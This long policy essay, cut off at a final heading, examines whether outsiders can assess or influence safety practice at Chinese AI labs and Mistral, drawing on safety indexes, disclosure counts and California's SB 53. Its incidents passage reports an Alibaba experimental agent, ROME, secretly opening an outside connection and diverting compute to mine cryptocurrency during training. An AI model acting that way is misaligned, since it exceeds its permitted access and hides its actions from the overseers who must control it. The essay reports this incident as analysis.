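# Can safety practice at Chinese AI labs be assessed and influenced, and is Mistral different?

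## The argument that labs out of reach escape scrutiny

Safety practice is what an AI developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its models, such as testing them for skill at cyberattacks and deciding beforehand which results would stop a release. It is distinct from how safe a particular model proves in a test. Most of what outsiders know about safety practice concerns a few frontier companies, those that make the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A recurring argument in AI governance holds that outsiders scrutinize only these companies. A company in Hangzhou or Paris may be training a model nearly as strong, and on this view nobody outside it can find out what precautions it takes or get it to take better ones.

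### The companies and the terms

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Z.ai, called Zhipu until 2025, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world build on. Moonshot, another Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, rattled Silicon Valley because it performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

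Mistral, based in Paris, is the leading European AI developer. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023. Like the Chinese companies, it trails the American leaders, but it is subject to European Union law.

All five have released models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own machines, study it and alter it. The download does not include guardrails, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model on its own servers. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as a reason why open models may be riskier than closed ones, and added that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

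A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for, which results it considers too dangerous and what it does in response. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found no such policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba and urged Mistral to publish one. DeepSeek later released a risk policy, in December.

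### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To assess a lab's safety practice, outsiders need the lab to disclose it or to let them in.
2. To change that practice, someone needs leverage over the lab, whether through law, money, access, example or persuasion.
3. Labs behind the frontier disclose less and are less exposed to leverage.
4. Labs under another government disclose less and are less exposed to leverage.
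5. So the safety practice of such labs goes largely unseen and largely unchanged.

The conclusion contains a claim about knowledge and a claim about influence, and either could be true without the other. Researchers might learn a great deal about a Chinese model but have no way to get its maker to fix anything. Conversely, American limits on chip exports may slow a lab down without revealing what it tests for.

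People who make this argument often conflate being behind the frontier with being abroad. Mistral is behind, but it operates in a jurisdiction with an AI law. Moonshot is outside US jurisdiction but not far behind. xAI, which is American, got a failing grade in the summer index alongside DeepSeek and Mistral, so neither distance nor nationality can fully explain poor practice. The argument also needs to specify whose reach the labs are out of. Amodei's phrase in the Anthropic post is "out of reach of US law", but the same Chinese labs are well within reach of Beijing.

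### The race to the top

Anthropic has long worked from a more hopeful theory, which it calls a "race to the top". Under this theory, if one developer shows that a company can take safety seriously and still compete at the frontier, its rivals will come under pressure to match it. Regulators can require every company to do what one has proved feasible, and engineers and customers may prefer the company that takes safety seriously. Good practice then spreads without anyone having formal power over the labs that lag behind.

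Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a careful company has to be at the frontier because the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. The essay concedes that research done for safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. It also promises public commitments to develop models past a certain level of capability only if they can meet safety standards.

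That essay doesn't use the phrase "race to the top". It appears by November 2023, in the introduction to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, where Anthropic hoped for a race to the top in safety frameworks, with "both companies and countries" building on each other's ideas. So the theory was meant to cross borders almost from the start. Anthropic had released its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called it the first policy of its kind and said that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* still lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value.

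Critics dispute several parts of this argument. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition produces some safety, since companies quickly fix problems that anger customers, but argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Its example is Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The essay calls the need for every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the adoption problem, and says that solving it requires regulation that raises the minimum standard. It also notes that Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that setting an example is enough on its own.

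*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) questions whether influence between labs explains why rivals now have similar frameworks, when similar regulation could explain this just as well. A reader commenting earlier on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* argued that a careful lab at the frontier makes everyone go faster, which is a strange thing to do if one sees even a one-in-three chance that safety is nearly unsolvable. Competitors' influence can also weaken safety practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited what competitors do.

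The theory has to work through weaker channels in China, because American regulators cannot bind labs there and few of the labs' engineers are choosing between Hangzhou and San Francisco. Some safety practices have spread there anyway. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes how Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks and then tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Nobody abroad could have forced it to do so, which makes this real evidence for influence by example, though it comes from a research institute and not from a company with a product to ship. Companies seem to adopt the wording of international commitments more readily than they comply with them. The same article reports that seventeen Chinese companies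 signed domestic commitments closely modelled on an international pledge in December 2024, and that none of the Chinese signatories of the international pledge had fulfilled it by October 2025. A reader's comment beneath the article disputes its account of the domestic commitments, citing disclosures that DeepSeek and others made in July 2025.

### The argument in the debate over a pause

The argument matters most politically when American companies explain why they will not stop first. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part, each able to check on the others. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in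 secret could take the lead. A lab that paused alone would mostly change who is in front. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set much the same conditions, and the Future of Life Institute observed that no company had committed to moving first.

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause unless China does too, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global pause could give safety researchers an extra year or two, and rated the chance of China joining as "very low", "but we should try". He thought a more realistic option was a slowdown in which democracies add security and export controls that constrain China, while China restrains its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party.

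Both halves of the argument apply to a pause. A lab that outsiders cannot observe might cheat, and a lab beyond American leverage might decline to join. Labs far behind the frontier matter much less, because the threat comes from labs close enough to overtake those that pause.

Chinese commentators have interpreted the same reasoning as strategy. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the state-backed Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the June proposal as part of a longer effort by Anthropic that also includes defence work and lobbying. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted a commercial interest too, since companies with closed models stand to gain when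 policymakers look harder at open ones. These interests don't make the argument about verification wrong, but the Chinese government's unwillingness is so far more an assumption than a finding. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported that when asked about Amodei's December post, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning neither accepted nor refused a pause, and called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus.

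### How a rule can miss a lab

A lab can also escape scrutiny because it falls below a law's thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, uses two. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP), counting later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework.

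A rough calculation shows where this leaves DeepSeek's most famous work. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a fragment of a word. DeepSeek's V3, the base on which it built R1, has 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

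That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and also below the EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. On that model alone, DeepSeek would have had no obligations under California's law, whatever its revenue. Alibaba clears the revenue test many times over, since affiliates count, so Qwen's obligations depend on compute. An investor-funded startup that trained a model above the compute threshold but didn't meet the revenue test would have to produce the reports but not a framework.

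Compute is a poor proxy for capability at these labs, because developers short of chips have a strong incentive to find methods that need less compute. One such method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei's post for Anthropic describes distillation as a way for Chinese labs to build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Distillation can also keep a model under a compute threshold, whether or not the developer intends it to.

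A lab's location may also make SB 53 hard to enforce. The law's definitions do not depend on where a developer is based, but California's attorney general must bring a civil action to impose its penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is hard to see how that would work against a company whose only presence in the state is model weights that people have downloaded. Anthropic supported the law, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has since asked for stronger, binding rules.

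### Do weaker models need the same scrutiny?

Perhaps the thresholds are right, and a lab some way behind the frontier needs less watching. Much of the case comes from Anthropic's own writing. If the worst dangers arise only near human-level capability, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, a regulator with few inspectors should send them to the frontier labs. In his July post, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones entirely. A trailing lab's delay also offers some protection, because defenders who get a more capable model first can start on repairs before that lab catches up. Anthropic reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme.

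The argument depends on whether a model's danger comes from its rank or its level of capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer because four others could do so first. The delay may also be short, as Amodei estimates that distillation can bring the best Chinese models within a few months of the American ones. A few months may help a good deal in fixing software vulnerabilities, although Anthropic says that repair already lags behind discovery. They may help very little in biology, since Amodei says that defences against a pandemic virus take years to build. A trailing lab that publishes its weights also gives up the guardrails that the leader relied on when it released a comparable model. Proportionality is therefore a good reason for a lab that is years behind to disclose little about its safety practice, but a weak one for Moonshot.

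### Can anyone test an open model without asking?

Open weights put the first premise in doubt. A researcher who has downloaded Qwen or Kimi needs no permission from Alibaba or Moonshot to prompt it, inspect its internals, or retrain it until it stops refusing to see what it can do. The file stays the same, so another team can repeat the test a year later. With a closed model, a researcher depends on the provider's terms and on whichever version is running that day. In this respect, the Chinese models are easier to assess than the American ones.

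However, the researcher has only the finished model. Its weights do not show which dangers the company tested for before release, or whether any result would have stopped the release. They reveal nothing about the company's unreleased models, and Amodei's July post for Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret for the army and the security ministry. Researchers may also lose access to new weights, since Stanford HAI sees no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open release. Testing a model also gives researchers no power over its developer, and even if the company publishes a safer version, the old one stays in circulation.

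### What would count as evidence

Each premise can be checked against cases, at least roughly.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment needs the lab's disclosure or consent | Tests of downloaded models leave the developer's own precautions a mystery | Tests of downloaded models let outsiders work out what the developer did or failed to do |
| Change needs leverage | Labs keep their habits until a law, a customer or a government moves them | A lab adopts a costly practice that nobody was in a position to demand |
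| Labs behind the frontier offer less disclosure and leverage | Under one government, disclosure falls as capability falls | Trailing labs publish as much as leading ones in the same country |
| Labs under another government offer less disclosure and leverage | Chinese labs disclose less than Western labs of similar capability, and ignore foreign rules even where they sell | Mistral does no better than its Chinese peers, or Chinese labs change their practice to keep a foreign market |

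A company that publishes nothing about dangerous-capability tests may have run none, or may have run them and kept the results private. The lack of publication supports the claim that outsiders cannot assess the company's testing, but it is much weaker evidence that the company did no testing.

Influence is harder to establish, because Dubach's objection applies to nearly every case. A Chinese lab that publishes a safety framework in 2026 could be responding to an earlier voluntary pledge, to several foreign examples or to pressure from its own government. Timing helps a little to show which one mattered, but a comparison helps more, ideally with a lab that signed the same pledge and saw the same examples but answers to a different government.

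## The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, is the most direct attempt to assess these labs side by side. This fourth edition grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute also wants the index to influence companies by making their safety practices comparable and so "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

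### How the institute grades a company

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company runs, or lets others run, on its current flagship model.
- Current harms (9): benchmark results, plus the company's record on privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4): the content of its published policy on severe risks.
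- Existential safety (4): its plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what it publishes, which pledges it has signed and how it deals with governments.

The evidence for this edition runs up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: technical documents, research papers, company policies, interviews and news reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April about matters they rarely disclose, such as how outside testers get access to a model.

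Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. Yi Zeng, who founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is the only one based in China. The index uses an absolute standard for each letter, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert grades every domain.

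An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, and a plus or minus changes a grade by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. The four governance indicators together therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

### The grades

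| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, summer 2026 | 2.66 (C+) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.65 (F) | 0.47 (F) | 0.33 (F) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | 2.67 (C+) | 1.12 (D) | 0.98 (D-) | 1.17 (D) | 1.02 (D) | not graded |
| Change | -0.01 | -0.24 | -0.11 | -0.52 | -0.55 | – |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
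| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

The overall letter grades are consistent with rounding down, which would make any score below 0.7 an F. If so, xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer changing a single D- to an F would move a company's overall score by 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, more than the 0.01 that separates the two companies. DeepSeek's lead over Mistral is about eight times that size.

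All three Chinese companies have dropped since the Future of Life Institute published its winter edition in December 2025, and DeepSeek dropped the most of any company. It went from D to F in both risk assessment and governance, and from C- to D- in information sharing. It is hard to say how much of this reflects a change at DeepSeek, because two of the eight winter reviewers left and one joined, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and DeepSeek had a new flagship model to document. In December the institute noted that DeepSeek's employees were speaking more openly about frontier risks and that the company was helping to write standards for them, but in July it listed no progress for DeepSeek.

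### Who answered the survey

Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took the response as a sign of influence. He said that more than half the companies now take part, whereas hardly any were interested at first, and that this "shows that they care," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But five companies also answered in the winter, with xAI in Meta's place, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one then too.

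Answering the institute's survey did little for Z.ai's grades. Responding is one of the indicators under information sharing, yet Z.ai got a D there, the same as Alibaba. In risk assessment, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model before release, while the institute recorded "No public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Z.ai's answer is much more useful than a blank to anyone trying to find out what a lab does, but all four companies got an F in that domain. The reviewers did call Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, which may benefit the company, but a lab that looked only at the scores would see no reason to reply.

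The institute prints a survey answer under Alibaba's name that describes emergency drills and a tested ability to withdraw a model within twelve hours, but it also reports that Alibaba never responded to the survey. The answer may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response the index praises. If the reviewers saw it under the wrong name, that is another reason to ignore the relative ranking of the two companies.

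### The briefing on Chinese law

American developers publish voluntary policies and long reports on their models, while Chinese developers deal more with the state, through filings, security assessments and official standards. A reviewer used to American practice could mistake the Chinese approach for a lack of care, so the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a briefing on Chinese law, kept from an earlier edition of the index. The briefing sorts Chinese instruments into five kinds, from binding national laws to policy guidance, and explains how far companies tend to follow each. Voluntary technical standards, for example, work in practice as a test of compliance because regulators refer to them. The institute admits it is not obvious whether a company's own promise or a government standard not yet in force is the better guide to behaviour, and it leaves that judgement to the reviewers.

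How much the briefing can correct depends on the domain. On watermarking, the institute credits all three Chinese companies with marking AI-generated text, because a national standard requires the marks and the government enforces it. It found no text watermarking at Anthropic or Mistral. Nobody appears to have checked the Chinese companies' output for the index, so the correction may go too far here. The briefing can hardly help with risk assessment. According to the briefing, no binding national rule in China deals with frontier risks, and the one relevant local regulation, in Shenzhen, does not cover these companies. The reviewers therefore had no legal compliance to credit, so a company that published nothing had nothing in its favour.

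Reviewers have also become less impressed by practices that Chinese law requires. In the winter they commended several of them, and the Future of Life Institute thought that rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger accountability than Western ones on some indicators. By the summer the institute told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". It added that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. The recommendations to the three companies are the same word for word, which suggests that the panel had little basis for distinguishing between them.

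The criticism is fair, because a company that does only what the law requires will do nothing about frontier risks if the law doesn't cover them. But a habit of following the rules closely could help anyone who wants to influence these labs, since such a company should change its practices when the rules change.

### Which labs get a grade at all

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so earlier and are still investing heavily. For this edition it used the 11 April 2026 ranking on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

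DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date. The institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of the company's sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. DeepSeek released V4 soon afterwards, in time for the reviewers to grade the company on it. Mistral is new to the index. It was probably included under the regional rule, as the only company the institute counts as European.

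The index does not grade Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, or ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Labs that the institute does not select get no survey, no recommendations and no bad press from a low grade. DeepSeek's F is the lowest grade among the three Chinese labs in the index, but ungraded Chinese labs may do less on safety than DeepSeek does.

The selection rule also means that a lab can lose its place in the index by falling behind. This supports the claim that trailing labs get less scrutiny, though here the cause is which labs the assessor chooses to review, not anything the lab conceals. A European lab is somewhat protected as long as it is the only candidate from its continent, but DeepSeek is not, because Z.ai and Alibaba already represent Asia.

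### How a blank becomes an F

The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. DeepSeek's entry for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, is an example of this problem.

The indicator asks whether a company systematically runs such tests before releasing a model. The institute draws its evidence from the documents developers publish with their models and divides it into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. In biology and chemistry alone, Anthropic's long entry for its Opus 4.7 model lists long virology tasks, a test of whether the model could get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use, and eleven experts who probed the model for dangerous help. DeepSeek's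 entry for V4 is "Not Mentioned" in all five areas.

On the other five indicators in the domain, the institute found no account of how DeepSeek draws out a model's full abilities in testing, no trials with human subjects, no public mention of outside testing before release and no bug bounty. It also found no independent review of evaluations at DeepSeek or any of the other eight companies.

The reviewer grades this evidence on a scale where a D means fragmented assessments, weak methods and no external review, and an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Because the evidence doesn't show even fragmented assessments, F is the natural choice, and the reviewers' average for DeepSeek was an F. Reviewers who give an F are therefore judging DeepSeek's testing from a fact about its documents. The F also implies that serious harm is uncontrolled, which none of the six entries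 supports or refutes.

A company with good test results has a reason to publish them, so the institute has some reason to count silence against a lab. When the institute asked Z.ai about outside testing, the company said there had been none, which slightly supports that inference. But Z.ai's answer is little evidence of what DeepSeek does in private, and a Chinese lab may expect to benefit less than an American one from impressing Western reviewers.

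Reviewers also treated missing information inconsistently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Alibaba got a D-, higher than all three, even though the reviewers found a documented case of retaliation there. On safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba have published none but still got a D-, with some credit for having safety teams and signing pledges. xAI has published one and got a D, so a published framework was worth about one step at the bottom of the scale.

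### Evidence that does not depend on disclosure

The companies' silence matters least in the current harms domain, because outsiders can run benchmarks on a model without its maker's help. The index uses four benchmarks. Two from Stanford, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and AIR-Bench has 5,694 test prompts. TrustLLM also measures qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. The fourth, a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tests whether a model lies under pressure or helps with hazardous virology, among other things. Lower scores on the dashboard are better.

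| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | Grok 4.3 (xAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (best = 1) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench (best = 1) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM (best = 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 34.8 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 69.3 |

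Alibaba's model has the best HELM Safety score of any company in the index, and Z.ai's model has the best AIR-Bench score. Mistral's model comes last on all four tests, so Mistral's F for current harms is much better founded than its F for risk assessment. However, these tests measure the models, not the companies' safety practice, and one reviewer equated passing them with "basic functionality". The institute also found nothing to stop people from removing the safeguards from DeepSeek's, Z.ai's or Mistral's open models.

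Incidents sometimes reveal more about practice. Alibaba's researchers reported that ROME, an experimental agent, had opened a hidden connection to an outside address during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it before the research team did. Reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly, so the disclosure seems to have done the company no great harm. At DeepSeek, an outside security firm, Wiz, found an unprotected database exposing more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek listed no security contact, so Wiz had to guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles to reach the company. DeepSeek never replied, but it closed the database within about half an hour.

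Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-source work like its own, because its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This is partly true. Companies score lower on one indicator for releasing weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, but they score higher on the privacy indicator for making the same weights available to run privately. Z.ai also publishes its best model's weights, and it got a C- for current harms where Mistral got an F. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, but the institute could find neither at Mistral.

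### The institute's own position, and SaferAI's ratings

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner. Axios noted that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Tegmark blamed the winter grades on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the summer edition. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

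These views probably matter most in the existential safety domain, where every company outside the top three got an F. A rough estimate of the domain's effect on their overall grades can assume that each of those Fs was a zero, which makes dropping the domain help the most. Without the domain, Z.ai would rise to 1.06 and Alibaba to 1.04, both a D, and xAI would rise to 0.78, a D-. DeepSeek would have 0.56 and Mistral 0.40, both still an F. A less worried panel might also have graded the other domains more generously, but DeepSeek's and Mistral's failing grades do not depend on the institute's concern with superintelligence.

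SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, provides a partial second opinion. Its first ratings covered six companies, none of them Chinese (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Time). Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5. Mistral and Meta were both rated "very weak", and xAI got zero because, according to SaferAI's founder, it had published almost nothing about risk management. Mistral therefore did badly with both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, 21 months apart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the Institute's own reviewers did the grading.

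SaferAI has since concentrated on published frameworks, which it scores on 65 criteria. A framework that does not mention a principle gets 0% for it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the criteria to the twelve companies that had published a framework. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists twelve developers with such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company is among them.

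SaferAI's scores therefore cannot be used to check the Chinese grades. When a company has no published framework, the Future of Life Institute gives it a low grade, while SaferAI's 2025 study leaves it out. A low grade draws attention to the gap, but it can look like a measurement of something that nobody has measured. Publishing a framework would only partly solve this. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in existing frameworks so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

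## A count of safety results published with 857 Chinese models

Counting what companies publish takes less judgement than grading them, and a count can include labs that the Future of Life Institute leaves out. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count covering nine Chinese developers. They are the three in the AI Safety Index (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai), Moonshot, the internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and two Shanghai startups, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for each of 857 models that these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

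### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, a result counted only if it was specific, public and tied to a particular version of a model. It could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company takes safety seriously did not count.

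| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The rows don't account for every release. They list nine results at launch and 16 afterwards, so six of the 31 are missing, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date them. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. Antipov describes the 813 as releases without public test results, but that would leave 44 releases with results, not 31. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes the 813 as releases with no safety disclosure at all. That fits the numbers better, since the other 13 could have come with some statement about safety but no result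 for the specific model.

For late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Six weeks is a long time for an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall it if a test turns out badly. A late result can still help a business decide whether to use the model, but it gives outsiders no evidence that the developer knew the result when it decided to release it.

Of the nine results published by launch day, only four covered behavioural safety, such as how the model responds to harmful requests. Three covered the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, so at least two of the nine covered neither. According to Antipov, Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which fits the Future of Life Institute's view that Z.ai is more open than its Chinese peers.

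### How the denominator shapes the result

The 3.6% share depends heavily on what counts as a release. Nine companies released 857 models in less than six years, or about three a week, so most of these must be smaller sizes, updates and specialised versions rather than major new models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, for example, it also published R1-Zero, an experimental precursor, and six small models trained on R1's outputs. If each counts as a release, a thorough safety report on R1 alone would give DeepSeek a score of one in eight for that day.

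A company that has found its largest model unable to help with a biological weapon can reasonably assume the same of a much weaker version without testing it. The smaller version still needs its own test of how well it refuses harmful requests, because developers often train small models differently and the process can weaken refusals.

The long period also lowers the share. A Chinese language model from 2021 could barely hold a conversation, and few developers anywhere published dangerous-capability evaluations before 2023. Missing results for such models are weak evidence of how a company treats the models it makes now.

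Old models cannot explain the whole gap, though. SemiAnalysis also looked at reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and have only been common since late 2024. Antipov reports that 93% of these had no published safety results, which is hardly better than the figure for all releases, even though they are recent and include the most capable models. Small variants may still inflate the 93% figure.

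If each of the nine companies released only two major models a year from January 2025 to mid-September 2026, a low estimate for most of them, they released about 30 in total. Even if all nine launch-day results came with major models, the share of those models with results would be roughly 30%, or 10% for tests of cyber or biological capabilities. The true shares are probably lower, since some of the nine results may belong to earlier or minor models. Counting only major models could therefore raise the share from 1% to something like 10 or 20%, but test results would still not be a normal part of a major Chinese release.

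The count includes no Western companies, so it cannot show that Chinese developers are unusual. Anthropic would do very well in a similar count, partly because it publishes a long safety document with each major model and partly because it releases few models. A company that publishes dozens of open models in many sizes would do worse, even if it took the same care with its flagships. Testing the argument about labs out of reach would require a comparison with other developers of open models, such as Meta and Mistral, using the same rule for variants.

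### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index does include Western companies. The third edition, from December 2025, rates thirteen developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. A company gets either one point or none for each indicator, for a total score out of 100. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to make a model, its capabilities and risks, and what happens after people start using it. Companies could submit a report on their own practices, and the Stanford team collected public information on those that did not.

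| Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average across all thirteen companies was about 41. DeepSeek and Alibaba were both below it, but so were OpenAI and Meta, and DeepSeek was only three points behind OpenAI. Mistral scored lower than both Chinese companies, which we would not expect if being under another government made labs secretive. Mistral had scored 55 in the 2024 edition. Part of its fall comes from Stanford changing the indicators and making some of them harder, but the average fell by much less, from 58.

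Most of the indicators behind these totals have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so the totals are not safety scores. IBM's 95 reflects how fully it documents its models, which are modest and made for businesses. DeepSeek probably owes much of its 32 to its research papers, which explain in unusual detail how it builds and trains its models. A company can describe its architecture and training costs at length and still publish nothing about whether the model could help an attacker. This may be why DeepSeek scores higher than Alibaba here but got a lower grade in the AI Safety Index.

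The Stanford team also suggested that the big American companies cluster in the middle because they disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see no reason to lead. If that is right, embarrassment has some influence, but only on companies that expect their customers, staff or regulators to notice the score. That influence would be weaker on a Chinese lab whose users mainly care about price and performance.

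### The tests DeepSeek did not publish

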